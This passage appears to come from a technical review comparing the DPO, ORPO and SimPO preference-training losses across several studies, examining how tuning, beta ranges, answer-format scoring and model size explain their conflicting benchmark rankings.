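On the summaries, the three methods differ by 1.4 points over 500 samples, a gap that chance could easily produce. On Arena-Hard, each score has a confidence interval of about two points either way, so SimPO's lead over DPO is suggestive at most. Gorbatovski and colleagues write that, after tuning, the other methods do about as well as DPO or worse. This understates their Llama 3.1 8B results, where they describe ORPO as the best method overall.

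This is a large change from Meng and colleagues' results, in which ORPO trailed DPO in every setting on the length-controlled win rate. But the modified ORPO that caught up lacked the combined training stage that was the original's main selling point, and it had an additional setting to tune. The experiment shows that an odds ratio works about as well as DPO's log-ratio for scoring responses. It is also consistent with Meng and colleagues' test of SimPO with an added SFT loss, which suggested that the SFT term was ORPO's main handicap on chat benchmarks.

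On maths, SimPO came last at both model sizes. At 14 billion parameters, about two thirds of its deficit came from one benchmark, Minerva, where it scored 18.2% and DPO scored 23.7%. SimPO's best β at both sizes was 20, the highest value in the search, so a wider search might have improved its results.

ORPO's best β for maths was tiny, 0.001 for the smaller model and 0.005 for the larger one. At these values, almost every pair gets the same weight in the loss, however well the model already separates it. By contrast, with SimPO's best settings on the 14B model (β = 20 and a target margin of 0.05), a pair gets almost no weight once the gap in average log-probability exceeds about 0.3. The two methods still scored within 1.3 points of each other, which suggests that the weighting of pairs mattered little on this dataset.

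### Pairwise and pointwise losses

The main claim of the same study concerns a different property of the loss. DPO, ORPO and SimPO are all pairwise, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. A pointwise loss instead pushes the chosen response's score up and the rejected response's score down separately. ASFT, a method closely related to ORPO, uses the same odds in a pointwise loss, and its preference term simplifies to

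$$-\log P_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\big(1-P_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)$$

For the worked pair, ORPO's preference term is 0.538 and ASFT's is 1.259. If both log odds rise by 1, ORPO's term stays at 0.538 because the difference between them hasn't changed, but ASFT's rises to 1.321.

Gorbatovski and colleagues tested four pairwise and four pointwise methods. On Arena-Hard with Llama 3.1 8B, the pairwise methods scored 19.0% to 21.5% and the pointwise methods 13.5% to 17.3%. The cleanest comparison is between ORPO (pairwise, 20.9%) and ASFT (pointwise, 13.5%), because both use odds. Their 7.4-point gap is much larger than the 1.9-point gap between ORPO and DPO, which both use a pairwise loss but score responses differently.

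The test of this pattern used all 70 ways to divide eight methods into two groups of four. For the 8B model, it gave a p-value of 0.014 (1 in 70) on every measure, the lowest it can give. Results for the 3B model were mixed. On maths, the two groups did about equally well at 7 billion parameters but differed at 14 billion.

Their explanation is that all the responses to some prompts score high, while all the responses to others score low. A pointwise loss uses some of the model's capacity to remove these differences between prompts, although they don't affect which response is better. A pairwise loss is unaffected by them. On easy tasks the model has enough capacity for this, and on very hard ones neither loss works well, so the gap should appear mainly at intermediate difficulty. This fits their results, but they judged the difficulty of each task partly from those same results, so the explanation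 still needs a test in which the difficulty is known in advance.

The finding is of limited use for choosing among DPO, ORPO and SimPO, because all three are on the same side of the divide. It predicts only that they should perform similarly when well tuned.

### A reversal between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, aimed for a strictly controlled comparison. All methods used the same code, data and learning rate, and only the loss changed. The starting points were Qwen 2.5 Instruct models of four sizes. The preference pairs came from the models' own attempts at the GSM8K training problems, and the table gives accuracy on the GSM8K test set.

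| Model size | Before training | DPO | ORPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 19.6% | 34.0% | – | 26.1% |
| 1.5B | 31.2% | 49.8% | 53.9% | 38.2% |
| 3B | 10.7% | 14.4% | – | 6.9% |
| 7B | 75.8% | 83.9% | – | 85.8% |

The 1.5B scores for DPO, ORPO and SimPO are five-run averages from a separate experiment with 20 preference losses, which was the only experiment that included ORPO. SimPO goes from worst to best between 3 and 7 billion parameters, and Li concludes that rankings on small models don't predict those on larger ones.

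The SimPO settings make this conclusion doubtful. Li used β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5 at every size, so the target margin γ/β was 5, more than six times the highest that Meng and colleagues used. As explained earlier, a target this high leaves every pair with nearly the same weight throughout training. Li writes that the 20 losses used their published default settings, but SimPO's published β is at least 2. The poor results at small sizes therefore show how SimPO performs when it is badly configured.

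SimPO's first place at 7 billion parameters depends on the scoring method. Strict scoring counts only answers in the prescribed format, while flexible scoring can use a number found in the response even if it isn't in that format.

| Scoring, 7B model | SFT | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 76.4% | 83.9% | 85.8% |
| Flexible | 80.3% | 85.0% | 81.0% |

With flexible scoring, DPO leads SimPO by 4 points. Oddly, SimPO's score drops under this more lenient rule, possibly because the rule picks up other numbers that the model writes after its answer. Li acknowledges that differences in format drive the reversal, and suggests that training without a reference model makes the format easier to learn.

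Answer format also explains the strange dip at 3 billion parameters. Before training, that model scored 62.9% with flexible scoring but only 10.7% with strict scoring, because it rarely used the right format. DPO lowered its flexible score to 42.9%, and SimPO lowered it to 40.6%. Both methods made this model much worse at producing correct answers, but a ranking based on the strict scores doesn't show this.

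SimPO's lead of 2 points at 7 billion parameters is also small, given that each method effectively had one run at that size. A fault in the data loader had made runs with different random seeds identical, and after fixing it Li repeated the runs only at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. With 1,319 test problems, each score has a standard error of about one point even before any variation between training runs. That variation can be large. After the fix, SimPO's average at 1.5 billion parameters dropped from 43.4% to 38.7%.

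In Li's experiment, ORPO beat DPO by 4.1 points, with a p-value of 0.013. Li doesn't count this as significant, because comparing 19 methods with DPO calls for a stricter threshold of 0.0026. That threshold is right for testing whether any of the 19 beats DPO, but it is too strict for someone who planned from the start to compare only ORPO and DPO. Li also states that the experiment could reliably detect differences of 1 point, which is hard to believe when a difference of 4.1 points did not meet the threshold.

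But ORPO's 53.9% is no better than the 54.4% that SFT alone reached in Li's main experiment. On this task, ORPO may have beaten DPO simply because imitating correct solutions worked well.

None of these differences carried over to other tests. At 1.5 billion parameters, DPO scored 26.5% and SimPO 26.7% on MATH, a set of 5,000 harder problems, despite their gap of more than 10 points on GSM8K. On three tests of general reasoning, DPO averaged 59.2% and SimPO 59.0%. Much of the difference between the methods on GSM8K probably came from how well they taught its answer format.

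### ORPO's collapse on small chat models

*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (June 2026) reported much worse results for ORPO. Sinha, Garg and colleagues trained three chat models on UltraFeedback using LoRA, which freezes the model and trains small additional matrices. The table gives MT-Bench scores out of 10, with GPT-5.4-mini as the judge.

| Model | Before preference training | DPO | ORPO | SimPO |
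|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 4.84 | 4.70 | 4.70 | 4.59 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 6.33 | 6.45 | 2.12 | 6.62 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 7.35 | 7.39 | 5.41 | 7.33 |

DPO and SimPO stayed within 0.3 points of the starting models, too small a difference for MT-Bench to distinguish them. ORPO's drop on Llama is far too large to be noise, and it affected all eight question categories. In Meng and colleagues' comparison, ORPO only lowered the larger Llama-3-Instruct model's MT-Bench score from 6.9 to 6.8, so the drop here looks more like a failed training run than a typical effect of the ORPO loss. A learning rate much higher than the other methods' may have caused it, since DPO and SimPO hardly changed the same model's score.

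Sinha and colleagues mainly studied what happens inside the models. They trained a linear classifier to tell chosen from rejected responses using a model's internal activations. The classifier did worse on Llama and Qwen after DPO and ORPO than before preference training, and about the same after SimPO. But the DPO models' answers were as good as before, while the ORPO models' answers were much worse, so the classifier's performance doesn't predict answer quality.

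### Where the disagreements come from

Tuning explains the most extreme results but explains SimPO's lead on chat benchmarks less well than one might expect. The table lists how many combinations of settings each team tried for one model.

| Study | DPO | ORPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | 12 | 16 | 48 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | 18 | 24 | 7 |
| Li | 1 | 1 | 1 |

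Meng and colleagues gave SimPO four times as many tuning runs as DPO, while Gorbatovski and colleagues gave it fewer than half as many as DPO. SimPO scored higher than DPO on Arena-Hard in both studies, so a larger search can't be the whole reason for its lead.

The range of β values searched may matter more. DPO's best β in Gorbatovski and colleagues' chat experiments was 0.003 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.005 on Mistral 7B, both below the usual range of 0.01 to 0.1. Earlier comparisons may therefore have underestimated DPO. But values this low are risky, since Liu, Liu and Cohan saw DPO's win rate fall sharply at 0.005 on their own Mistral model.

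The starting model affects ORPO most. Starting the full ORPO loss from an SFT model helped in Meng and colleagues' experiments and hurt slightly in Gorbatovski and colleagues'. These results are compatible because the SFT models had learned from different data. Meng and colleagues trained their Base SFT models on UltraChat, so ORPO benefited from additional data. Gorbatovski and colleagues used the chosen responses from UltraFeedback for SFT, and ORPO's SFT term then trained on the same responses again.

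The source of the responses also matters, for a similar reason. ORPO learns largely by imitating the chosen response, which helps most when that response is better than what the model already writes. In Meng and colleagues' Base settings, where other models wrote the responses, ORPO trailed DPO by 0.4 points on Mistral and 6.0 on Llama 3. In the Instruct settings, where the models wrote their own, it trailed by 2.3 and 11.8 points. The starting models also differ between these settings, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the data. ORPO's large gain from better-ranked responses, described earlier, also fits the imitation explanation.

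The ranking of the methods can change with the task, even when one team tunes them all. Gorbatovski and colleagues found no real difference on short summaries, a small advantage for SimPO and ORPO on Arena-Hard, and a small advantage for DPO and ORPO on maths. SimPO's advantage appears mainly on benchmarks where a language model judges open-ended answers. SimPO's average log-probability score and target margin were developed on the same kind of benchmark.

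Model size has the weakest support as an explanation, although two papers emphasise it. Li found that the ranking changed with size, as did Hong and colleagues, but both studies kept the settings fixed as the models grew. When Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned each method separately on Qwen models of 7 and 14 billion parameters, SimPO came third at both sizes, behind DPO and ORPO, which were nearly tied. They tested only two sizes, both larger than most of the models in the other two studies, so size could still have a real effect among very small models.

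The scoring method can reverse a ranking without any change to the models. *ConfPO* scores ORPO above DPO on Mistral-Base, while Meng and colleagues ranked the same two models the other way. Li's 7B models also change places when the scoring accepts answers in other formats. Hong and colleagues' reward model was trained on the same preference dataset as the models it scored, so it could give higher scores to models that copy quirks of that dataset, such as a preference for longer responses, which might not affect another judge's scores.
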